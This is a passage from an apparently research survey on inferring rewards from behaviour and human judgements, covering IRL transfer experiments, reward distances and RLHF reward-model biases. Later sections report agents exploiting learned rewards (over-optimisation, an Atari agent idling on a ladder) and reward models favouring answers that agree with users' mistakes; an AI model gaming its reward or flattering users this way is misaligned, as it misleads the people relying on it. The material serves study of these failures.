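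Skalse and Abate prove that an error in the discount factor, however small, can cause a large error in the learned reward. The standard models are not ε-robust to such an error for any ε below 0.5, and the same is true for errors in the transition law. A distance of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees between the two rescaled rewards, viewed as vectors.

The model may also be wrong in some other way, with the person's behaviour always very close to its predictions but not identical. If the model is continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward cause small changes in behaviour, there is no guarantee better than the maximum distance of 1, because people who barely care about a choice behave almost the same whichever option they prefer. If room A is worth 0.01, the person presses left 50.2% of the time, and if it is worth −0.01, 49.8% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can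 therefore reverse the inferred preference.

Both results concern the worst possible reward, so they are less damaging in practice than they look. For someone who presses left 71% of the time, an error of one percentage point changes the estimated payoff of room A by only about 5%. The theorem about discount factors depends on rewards with large payoffs that nearly cancel, which an anchor action can rule out. Suppose an analyst of the car owner correctly assumes that a replacement has a payoff of −1, but uses a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9. They would value a year with a worn car at 2.26 instead of 2, and predict that owners would replace 26% of worn cars on the salted roads, when the true figure is 30%.

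Skalse and Abate note in the 2023 paper that restricting the possible rewards can remove the counterexamples, although most of their results still hold for restricted sets. They also report that Chan and colleagues, in 2021 experiments with many models of human bias, found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that making the model more accurate could reduce them.

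### A false belief recorded as a taste

The person's beliefs are harder to check than their patience. DDC usually assumes *rational expectations*, which means people know the true probability of each outcome. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. It lets the analyst estimate people's beliefs from what actually happened instead of inferring them from choices.

Suppose the chooser believes the transition probabilities are q, when they are really p. An analyst who assumes rational expectations can explain the behaviour perfectly with the reward

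r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ [q(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)

where V is the value the chooser expects from each state. The added term is the part of an action's expected value that comes from the false belief. Since the analyst assumes there are no false beliefs, they treat this part as something the person enjoys about the action.

A car owner who hasn't heard that the council is salting the roads still thinks a sound car has a one-in-ten chance of being worn a year later, but the chance is now one in two. To this owner, a sound car is worth 5.8 more than a worn one, so their optimism adds 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.8 = 2.1 to the apparent payoff of every choice that leaves them with a sound car. If the analyst knows that a replacement really has a payoff of −1, they have to subtract 2.1 from every payoff to match it. Keeping a worn car then seems to have a payoff of −0.1 instead of 2, so the analyst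 mistakes the owner's optimism about sound cars for a dislike of worn ones.

| | Real owner | Analyst's model |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from a year with a worn car | 2 | −0.1 |
| Worn cars replaced while the owner is mistaken | 85% | 85% |
| Worn cars replaced after the owner learns the true odds | 30% | 85% |
| Worn cars replaced if the salting stops and the owner never notices | 85% | 98% |

The model fits the original records perfectly but fails as soon as beliefs or roads change. A leaflet explaining the effects of salt would greatly reduce replacements, but the analyst would predict no effect, because in their model the owner already knows. If the salting stopped, the analyst would predict a response to a change that the owner never noticed. A machine that managed the car using the inferred reward would repeat the owner's mistake of replacing worn cars on the salted roads.

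Other errors can produce the same false taste. If the owner's beliefs were correct and the roads had never been salted, an analyst who wrongly assumed a discount factor of 0.5 would also infer a payoff of −0.1.

### What tennis players believe about their serves

Rational expectations should be most plausible when people have practised for years and have a lot to lose by being wrong. Professional tennis is a good place to test this because we can be fairly sure that the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. An analyst can then take the reward as given and try to infer the players' beliefs instead.

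In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) study where players aim their serves: to the receiver's left, right or body. Their data come from the Match Charting Project, in which volunteers record matches shot by shot. The main analysis covers ten pairings of elite players on hard courts, such as Nadal serving to Djokovic, each with about 1,000 to 2,400 serves. The state includes the score, whether it is a first or second serve, and the directions of recent serves, since repeating a shot may make it easier.

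Good tennis servers mix the directions of their serves so that the receiver can't predict them. If they mix optimally, every direction must give the same chance of winning the game, because otherwise they could gain by using the best one more often. Walker and Wooders (2001) found that the chances of winning a point were about equal across directions. Anderson and colleagues look at the whole game, where small advantages add up. A server who wins 50% of points wins 50% of games, but one who wins 55% of points wins 62% of games. For most of the pairings, they reject the hypothesis that all directions are equally good.

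Anderson and colleagues then ask what the players must believe. They estimate each server's chances in two ways. The first uses only the outcomes of past serves. The second also assumes that the server chooses well given their own beliefs, so it gives the beliefs that best fit both the choices and the outcomes. They do this for planning one serve ahead, one point ahead and over the whole game.

| Server and receiver | Games won | Games won according to the inferred beliefs, if the server plans the whole game | Predicted wins with accurate beliefs, planning one point at a time | Predicted wins with accurate beliefs, planning the whole game |
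|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 65% | 92% | 92% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 80% | 93% | 94% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81% | 76% | 87% | 88% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 58% | 86% | 87% |

If the players plan the whole game, their serves make sense only if they are too pessimistic about their chances. For that reason, whole-game planning fits best for only one of the ten pairings. Planning a point at a time fits best for four, planning a serve at a time for three, and a purely descriptive model for the other two. But the last two columns are almost the same, so players would lose very little by planning one point at a time if they knew their true chances. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the main problem is players' false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, rather than an inability to plan.

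The predicted gains are probably too large. They assume the receiver doesn't adapt, and Anderson and colleagues say a real opponent eventually would. Choosing the serve that looks best in noisy data also exaggerates its advantage. To check for this, Anderson and colleagues tested the recommended serves against 500 randomly altered sets of chances and still found large gains. However, they centred these sets on the estimates they had used to choose the serves, so some exaggeration may remain. Players also know things the data don't include, such as a sore shoulder. Anderson and colleagues argue that this can't explain why a strategy that ignores such information would win more often on average, but they acknowledge that only a field experiment could settle the matter.

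The study also depends on players caring only about winning. If some enjoy hitting an ace or playing a long rally, the analysis would record that preference as a false belief, the reverse of the car owner's problem. Conversely, an analyst who assumed that the players' beliefs were accurate would have to conclude that Nadal likes serving in certain directions for its own sake. That apparent preference would disappear once a coach showed him the statistics.

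### Estimating rewards, beliefs and patience together

Usually the reward is unknown as well, and the analyst has to restrict something else. One approach is to allow only a few specific biases, which works only if the right bias is among them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work from 2015 in which Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with the extent of their short-sighted planning and *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give extra weight to the present. The analyst can then treat a smoker's daily cigarette as a lapse instead of a considered preference.

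Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests that this needs some extra assumption or data, because the same records can't determine both the planner and the reward. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues had significant practical difficulties.

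Some results on patience are more encouraging. Rawat and Rust's 2026 survey cites a proof by Abbring and Daljord that choices can reveal the discount factor, a measure of patience, if people have rational expectations and the reward meets certain restrictions. For example, if two situations offer the same immediate payoffs but lead to different futures, any difference in behaviour shows how much people value the future.

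The survey also cites Yao and colleagues (2024), who show that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both the reward and the experts' discount factors, provided the experts share a reward and the environment is rich enough. In the two-door game, observing two people with different unknown discount factors would give us two equations but four unknowns: the payoffs of the button and the room, and the two discount factors. In a larger environment, each additional person adds only one unknown discount factor but reveals many more choice probabilities.

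## Do learned rewards transfer in machine-learning experiments?

Researchers usually test transfer by writing a reward themselves and training an "expert" program on it. They then hide the reward, infer one from the expert's behaviour, and train a fresh agent on the inferred reward in an altered environment. Since they know the true reward, they can score the fresh agent exactly. These experts don't have false beliefs or bad habits, so inferring their reward is easier than inferring what a person wants.

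### Separating the reward from the shaping

The best-known experiments come from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method trains two networks against each other. An *imitator* chooses actions, and a *discriminator* estimates the probability that a given move came from the expert:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here π is the imitator's probability of taking the action, and f is a score that the discriminator learns. Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator learns to tell the imitator's actions from the expert's, and then the imitator learns to take actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

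Once the imitator matches the expert, the discriminator's best output is D = ½ for every move. Then exp(f) = π(a | s), so f = log π(a | s). This is the trivial estimator again, which fits the old behaviour perfectly but makes an agent repeat it in any new environment.

Fu and colleagues avoid this by splitting the score into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + βh(s′) − h(s)

The first part, g, is the reward to keep, and h is a potential that is discarded after training. If the true reward depends only on the state and the environment meets the theorem's conditions, g converges to the true reward plus a constant. Under the same conditions, h converges to the value function, so it captures the future reward the expert expected in the old environment.

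"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" first tests transfer in small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where only one state gives a reward. When the learned reward, g, depended only on the state, the method recovered the true reward, and an agent retrained on it behaved optimally under a new transition law. When g could also depend on the action, it became a version of the advantage, and the retrained agent did only slightly better than one acting at random.

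### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Two harder tests followed. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal, and has to go round a wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant learns to run, and then the researchers shrink and disable its two front legs. The original ant ran sideways, but the disabled one has to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs.

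The table gives average scores over five runs in the altered environments. Higher is better.

| What the agent used | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, retrained | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on the state only, retrained | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward can depend on the action, retrained | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Behaviour copied by adversarial imitation, not retrained | −29.9 | −58.8 |

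The last row is for *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL also uses a discriminator, but that discriminator ends up giving ½ for every input, so a new agent couldn't learn from it. GAIL's useful output is a decision rule, and Fu and colleagues ran the old rule in the new environment. The rule moves a four-legged ant's legs to drive it forwards. It scored 1,359 with the ant intact, not far below the expert's 1,538, but its movements depend on legs that don't work in the new environment.

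This comparison is a little unfair to imitation, because the other agents could practise in the new environment and the agent using the copied rule could not. But the agent in the third row also practised and did about as badly. So the state-only reward succeeded because it was restricted to states, not because its agent could practise. That restriction suits a task like reaching a particular place in a maze.

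Restricting the reward to depend only on the state lowers performance when the restriction doesn't suit the task. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, with no change of environment, it cut the score of adversarial IRL from 1,840 to 892. The restriction also isn't enough by itself to make a reward transfer. An earlier adversarial method, which judges whole paths instead of single moves, scored −41.8 in the maze and −43.4 with the ant even with a state-only reward. It had trouble learning even the original tasks.

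In the maze, the learned reward closed 98% of the gap between the copied rule's score and the true reward's score, but with the ant it closed only 51%.

### Later attempts

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, repeated the ant experiment with a different method, which adjusts a state-only reward until an agent trained on it visits each state about as often as the expert does. They wanted a reward that could train a new agent from scratch, which adversarial training doesn't reliably produce. The discriminator only has to separate the expert from the current imitator, so it can lose the ability to detect the flaws of earlier ones. Fu and colleagues had noticed this problem and added moves from the previous 20 rounds to the discriminator's training data to reduce it.

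On the disabled ant, Ni and colleagues' reward scored 141.1, and an older maximum-entropy method with a state-only reward scored 145.5. Both are slightly better than adversarial IRL's 130.3 but still less than half of the 315.5 from the true reward. With the ant intact, a new agent trained on their reward had reached 82% of the expert's score. (Their table repeats Fu and colleagues' figures for adversarial IRL and the true reward. It also gives GAIL's score as −29.9, which is Fu and colleagues' result for the maze. Their figure for the ant was −58.8.)

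Ni and colleagues couldn't get adversarial IRL to work even in the original environments. They report that it "performs poorly even after tremendous tuning", and it never exceeded 19% of the expert's score on any of four standard robots. The method failed to learn the task, so these results don't show whether its rewards transfer.

In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) attribute poor transfer to the algorithm that trains the imitator. Several other groups had also found poor transfer but blamed the method's theory. Some training algorithms learn only from the agent's latest behaviour, while others reuse experience from earlier versions of the agent. Reuse saves data, but the algorithm has to reweight the old experience, which adds noise that makes the learned reward less accurate. Reuse is an advantage once the reward is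 fixed and the only task is to train a new agent on it.

They therefore learned the reward with PPO, which does not reuse old experience, and retrained with SAC, which does. They tested this combination on three changes of maze and two changes to the ant, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. In all five tests, the retrained agent came close to one trained on the true reward. Learning the reward with SAC gave poor results. This fits the earlier work, since Fu and colleagues' algorithm did not reuse old experience and Ni and colleagues had replaced it with SAC.

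Zhang and colleagues also argue mathematically that the environment rarely prevents the reward from being identified. Let **P** be the table of transition probabilities, averaged over the expert's actions. They claim that a state-only reward is identified up to a constant if **P** − I has rank |S| − 1, and prove that large random tables almost always meet this condition.

The rank condition on **P** − I does not seem sufficient. Suppose two buttons always have exactly the same effect. The expert presses them equally often whatever the rooms are worth, so the records contain no information about the reward, but **P** − I can still have the required rank. Averaging over actions removes the differences between them, and in Cao and colleagues' theorem those differences make a state-only reward identifiable. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that relies on the rank condition,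 though they cover only two families of simulated tasks, both of which suit a state-only reward.

### Choosing environments that expose mistakes

All of these experiments infer the reward from one environment and rely on the state-only restriction to make it transfer. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Thomas Kleine Buening, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis instead infer the reward from several environments. Their method changes the environment between demonstrations, each time choosing one where it predicts the current reward estimate will perform worst. For example, if the estimate rewards following the usual route through a maze rather than reaching the goal, a good choice would be a maze where that route is blocked.

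Villin and colleagues report that this produced rewards that transferred better, from fewer demonstrations, than choosing environments at random. It came with no guarantee, and it requires a lot of computation. The number of times the learner has to train agents in round k is proportional to k times the number of candidate environments. With 100 candidate mazes, the twentieth round alone would take on the order of 2,000 training runs.

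Villin and colleagues also tested this method and two more from imitation learning in the 1,000 new environments. The table compares them with two of the earlier results, again by worst loss multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

| What the learner used | Training environments evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen by Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
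| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour copied from several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward, one environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL's discriminator used as a reward, one environment only | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Buening and colleagues' method for choosing environments helped only when some environments were much more distinctive than others. When the environments were equally distinctive, taking them in turn worked slightly better.

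The method in the third row learns one decision rule from experts in several environments. In the first column it did far better than a reward inferred from a single environment, so the variety of training environments mattered more than whether the learner copied behaviour or inferred a reward. With the same variety, though, inferred rewards did better than copying in both columns. The last row confirms that GAIL's discriminator is a poor reward, since the learner had the worst results even though here it could optimise again for each new transition law.

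### Measuring a reward without retraining

A retrained agent may score low because of the learned reward or because of the training algorithm, as the history of adversarial IRL shows. A high score can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C. An agent that has learned the order A, C, B will go to A and seem reliable. If A becomes unreachable, it will go to C, which the user likes least.

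They propose to compare the learned reward with the true one directly, using a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The first step removes any potential shaping by converting each reward R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [ βR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − βR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters inside the brackets are states and actions drawn at random. If someone has added a potential to the reward, the first two averages cancel its effects at s′ and at s, and the third removes what remains, which is a constant. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a wide range of moves. The distance is

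√((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for exact opposites.

In the two-door game, the EPIC distance between the true reward and its shaped version, which gives 0.9 for arriving in room A, is 0. The rival reward, which gives 0.9 for pressing the left button, is 0.78 from the true one if we weight every conceivable move between the hall, the rooms and the end of the game equally. EPIC therefore detects a difference that no record from the original hall could show.

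*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) treats a similar result as a defect in EPIC. The paper found that EPIC scored one method's rewards very differently from the others', and argues that EPIC can wrongly separate rewards that lead to similar behaviour. That is a fair complaint if the reward will only be used in the original environment, but the separation is useful for transfer.

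Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the loss even under a new transition law. An agent that optimises the learned reward loses at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − β)

where K is large if the agent often makes moves that were rare in the comparison. When the comparison weights all moves equally, K is at most |S|²|A|. For the car owner, with two states, two actions and β = 0.9, that is 8, so a distance of only 0.01 would still allow a loss of nearly 13 times the size of the reward. In practice, then, the guarantee is weak. A large distance doesn't prove that the reward will fail, either. If actions have no effect on the next state, no reward can lead to a worse result than any other.

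EPIC distance may still be a useful predictor. Gleave and colleagues ran an experiment inspired by Fu and colleagues' transfer test, and report that a low distance predicted good performance by the trained agents.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that calculating EPIC exactly requires the reward for every possible move, which is feasible only in small environments. Larger environments need sampling. Learned rewards have an additional problem, which *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a home robot. EPIC pairs states at random, so it uses the reward for teleporting across the room. A network that was not trained on such moves will give an arbitrary number for them, and enough of these numbers can make the distance meaningless.

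An alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), compares reward functions using next states drawn from a model of the environment. This keeps the comparison close to transitions that can happen, and reward shaping still doesn't affect it. In simulations of several agents navigating around each other and of a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained agents much better than the other methods did.

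Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD for settings where the transition law is unlikely to change much between training and use. EPIC includes impossible moves because a new environment might make them possible. An analyst worried about transfer therefore has to choose between EPIC, which covers the new moves but relies on unreliable reward values for them, and DARD, which uses reliable values but leaves out many of the new moves. Both distances also require the true reward or a good substitute, which is available for a benchmark but usually not for a person.

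### When the environment stays the same

A learned reward can fail even when the transition law doesn't change. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Jeremy Tien and colleagues learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. The rewards predicted new comparisons very accurately, but agents trained on them often performed badly. Some of the rewards relied on incidental features that correlated with good behaviour in the training data. An agent that optimises such a reward seeks out the feature and reaches situations where the correlation no longer holds, so the predicted reward rises while the true reward falls.

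These failures show that accuracy on new examples of the old behaviour is a poor test of a reward, even if the reward will be used in the same environment. A changed environment can also break the link between the feature and good behaviour before the agent has optimised anything.

The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Matt Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million trips to estimate a reward with 360 million parameters that represents how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes based on this reward were 16–24% better by the project's measure of route quality. This is strong evidence that IRL can work at very large scale with real people, whose choices are much messier than a simulated expert's.

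Good route recommendations for new trips are weaker evidence of transfer. The reward has to do more than reproduce past journeys, because a new trip may need a route that nobody in the data has taken, but the environment hasn't changed if the roads and traffic work as they did before. With so many parameters, a reward could assign a high value to a particular road because it leads to a fast bridge, much as the rival reward assigns value to the left button. Its recommendations would be good until the bridge closed. A test of transfer would compare the predicted routes with the ones that travellers chose after the closure.

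The same distinction applies to self-driving cars. Driving through a junction missing from the training data tests whether the reward covers new cases. Ice on a familiar junction changes the effect of braking, which tests whether the reward stays valid under a new transition law.

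## What do reward models trained on human judgements capture?

Chatbot developers usually infer a reward from people's judgements rather than from their behaviour. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a network called a *reward model* learns from many such choices to score any answer. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, a process called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Sometimes another AI system does the rating, but the method is otherwise the same.

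### From comparisons to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′,

probability that the rater picks y = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

This is the softmax rule for two options with τ = 1. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula contains only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to that prompt would not change any prediction. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that potential shaping reduces to this kind of shift when a task has only one step. The shift is harmless because the chatbot only chooses among answers to the same prompt. For single answers, comparisons can in principle reveal everything about the reward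 that affects the choice.

Ratings determine the reward much less precisely when a task has several steps. Raters typically compare two *segments*, which are short recordings of an agent at work, and the formula uses the total reward of each segment. Suppose raters watch complete attempts to fix a bug, and the attempts that succeed are exactly those in which the agent opened a certain file. A reward for opening the file would then fit the ratings as well as a reward for fixing the bug.

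In the two-door game, too, comparing "pressed left and reached room A" with "pressed right and reached room B" gives the same single equation as watching the person press buttons. But a rater can also judge things that never happen in the original hall. If the rater is indifferent between reaching room A by the left button and reaching it by the right, the buttons must be equally good, and we learn as much from that answer as we would from swapping the doors. Comparisons can therefore be more informative than behaviour if raters are asked about the right cases.

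### What counts as a new environment?

The conditions in which a reward model is used can change in several ways. People may ask about new subjects, and new users may want different things than the original raters did. A chatbot may start working with tools such as a web browser or a database, where each action affects what it can do next. Even if none of this happens, training shifts the chatbot's answers towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including kinds of answer that no rater saw.

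Only the work with tools clearly involves a new transition law. With a single answer there is no next state, so the reward model only has to score unfamiliar text sensibly, which is closer to the ordinary problem of learning from limited data. But this distinction no longer holds if the raters' judgements include a forecast of what will happen next.

### Judging a step by its prospects

A robot might receive a reward of −1 for every step it takes before it reaches a door. One recording shows it taking two steps straight towards the door, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the standard formula predicts that raters will have no preference, but most people would surely prefer the first.

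In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume instead that people judge a segment by its *regret*, or how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. The same group had found in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that regret describes real raters' choices better than total reward does. The regret of one step is V(s) − Q(s, a), the negative of the advantage. So if raters judge by regret and a developer fits the standard formula, the resulting "reward" is the advantage under the best decision rule.

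In the original environment, this mistake does little harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative one, so an agent that maximises total advantage will always choose the best action. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why the standard method works so well even though it is a poor description of how people judge.

The harm is greater in a new environment because the advantage, like the trivial estimator log π(a | s), makes an agent repeat the old behaviour under any transition law. If a rater who knows the old roads judged the car owner's decisions by regret, the fitted reward would be 0 for replacing a worn car and −1.9 for keeping it. A machine that optimised this reward on the salted roads would still replace worn cars, although keeping them is now better.

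Approximate advantages cause problems even when the environment stays the same. Comparing segments of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step, but such a constant matters when the agent can decide how long a task lasts. If a loop of actions has a positive total, the agent does best to repeat it forever. In 1,080 runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared optimising the learned function as a reward with simply taking the action it scores highest. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better.

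Chatbot training fits this account quite well. Developers commonly treat each reply as if the conversation ended there, which is hard to justify if the scores are rewards but correct if they are advantages. On that reading, a score includes the rater's expectations about how the user will respond. For example, raters might favour a clarifying question because they expect the user to answer it. If a company put the chatbot in an automated process where nobody answers, the question would be useless but would still score highly.

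### Means mistaken for ends

Raters might also judge a segment by where it ends up. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, model a rater who adds the reward received during the segment to the value of its final state. When two segments are single moves from the same state, the reward at the start cancels, and the choice depends only on the values of the two destinations. They prove that if such comparisons link all the states, the standard method with unlimited data returns the value function plus a constant.

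Their main example has three states. The agent begins in a common state that gives no reward. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance ε of reaching a middle state, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a reward of M and sends it back to the common state. The agent aims to maximise its average reward per period.

Take ε = 0.01 and M = 20. An agent that always moves on needs an average of 102 periods for each round trip and gains 20 − 1 = 19, or 0.19 per period. That is the best possible result, and the worst is to stay in the middle state at −1 per period. The table shows what happens if the learned reward is the value function, or a blend of 93% true reward and 7% value. (Values are relative to the common state.)

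| | True reward | Value used as reward | 7% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle state | −1 | 18.6 | 0.37 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.99 |
| Average from always moving on | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Average from staying in the middle | −1 | 18.6 | 0.37 |

With either learned reward, the agent stays in the middle state and gets the worst possible true result. A blend with just over 6% value is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has the same effect once M is large enough and ε is small enough. The middle state's value is almost as high as the goal's, so when M is large, even a small share of that value outweighs the penalty of 1. When ε is small, the agent can rarely collect the goal's reward, so moving on gives a low average reward.

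The same error in a learned reward can change an agent's behaviour in one environment but not in another. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the middle state +1 instead of −1. At ε = 0.01, the agent stays in that state, because 1 is more than the 0.21 it would average by moving on. At ε = 1/15, moving on averages 1.24, so the agent correctly moves on.

Mistaking value for reward is worse than mistaking advantage for reward, because the learned reward can fail even in the environment where the raters made their judgements. An agent rewarded with the value itself collects that reward again in every period it stays in the same state. Potential shaping instead rewards *increases* in value, so the agent gains nothing by standing still.

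Something like this happened in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value, so their theorem describes a mechanism but doesn't establish how common it is.

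### Scoring the steps of a proof

Mathematics offers a more direct test, because we can check whether a step is correct separately from whether it is promising. Some reward models score each step of a solution. Human labels for the steps are expensive, so a common substitute is to have a language model complete the solution several times from a given step, and to label the step correct if any completion reaches the right answer. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a reward model trained on these labels learns how likely the completing model is to succeed from that step, rather than whether the step is correct.

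*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared three sources of labels. It tested each reward model on choosing the best of eight solutions and on finding the first wrong step in a solution. The second test uses an F1 score, which is high only if the model both finds errors and passes correct solutions.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Correct answers, best of eight | F1, school problems | F1, olympiad problems |
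|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 74.0 | 19.4 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 60.9 | 39.4 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 68.2 | 50.7 |

The model trained on completions did best at choosing answers and at finding errors in easy problems, but it did much worse than the others on olympiad problems. It passed only 41% of the entirely correct olympiad solutions, against 87% for the model trained on human labels, despite training on more than three times as many examples. We would expect this if the score measures the completing model's chance of solving the problem from a given step (its value) rather than whether the step is correct (its reward), since a weak solver often fails to finish a hard problem from a correct step. The completion labels are also noisy for other reasons, so confusing value with reward may not explain the whole gap.

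### Length, confidence and agreement

Reward models also pick up features that merely accompany good answers. If raters tend to prefer longer answers because they contain more information, a reward model may learn to reward length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard leaderboard, for such biases.

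To test for length bias, researchers generated a wrong answer and two right ones, one concise and one padded, to school mathematics problems. The wrong answer and the concise right one averaged about 180 words, and the padded one averaged 477. The oldest reward model did no better than chance at choosing between the two short answers, but it often preferred the padded answer to the wrong one. The developers of several newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

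All five models preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that phrase to the right answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The models also tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user. When Fein and colleagues had the user suggest a wrong answer to questions that each model could otherwise answer correctly, the models preferred the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) scored 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. For roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

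Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues recorded a reward model's internal activity on hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, took the average difference, and deleted that component before the model computed its score. The method reduced the biases against hedging and for or against length, and in some models the bias towards answers in certain positions. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell by less than a percentage point. The method failed for agreement, because it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also affecting agreement with users who were right. Agreeing is often correct, so deleting the component also removes useful information.

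### Rewording and new tasks

Reward models can lose accuracy even when only the wording changes, which should be the easiest kind of change to handle. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered pairs of answers from RewardBench, a popular test of reward models, in 28 ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typos and putting spaces around punctuation. They then tested ten leading reward models. All of them lost accuracy, and some fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

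One alteration exposed a flaw in the original test's mathematics questions, where the right solution always put the final answer in a box and the wrong one always put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Of the seven models that output a numerical score, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations, so the leaderboard didn't reliably identify even the best model.

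Wu and colleagues then trained a new reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares the new model's accuracy with that of a model trained in the standard way.

| Questions | Standard: original | Standard: altered | Paraphrase training: original | Paraphrase training: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
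| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training roughly halved the drop in accuracy on altered questions for both kinds of chat, and it helped with alterations that were nothing like paraphrases. But it reduced accuracy somewhat on the original questions, and on safety it made the model slightly less accurate even on the altered ones.

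Reward models face further problems on new kinds of tasks. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) searched a wide pool of prompts for cases where reward models disagree most, and its ranking of the models differed significantly from those of earlier benchmarks. *ToolRM* (2025) found large gaps in performance on tasks with tools, even among leading language models and specialised reward models. Judging a whole sequence of actions also involves more criteria than judging a single answer. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) lists keeping to a consistent plan, recovering from errors and refusing well, which a rater of single answers may not see.

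### Pushing the score upwards

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton gave the classic demonstration of *over-optimisation* in 2023. They used one reward model as a stand-in for people and trained other reward models on its choices. As they optimised a chatbot harder against one of the trained models, the chatbot's score from that model kept rising, while its score from the stand-in rose and then fell. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the gap between the two scores measures how far the chatbot is exploiting quirks of the trained reward model.

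Later work has shown that the true reward doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which it can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An error does damage when it favours answers that optimisation can reach. A reward model that scores every answer 5 too high is wrong about all of them but favours none of them, so it causes no decline.

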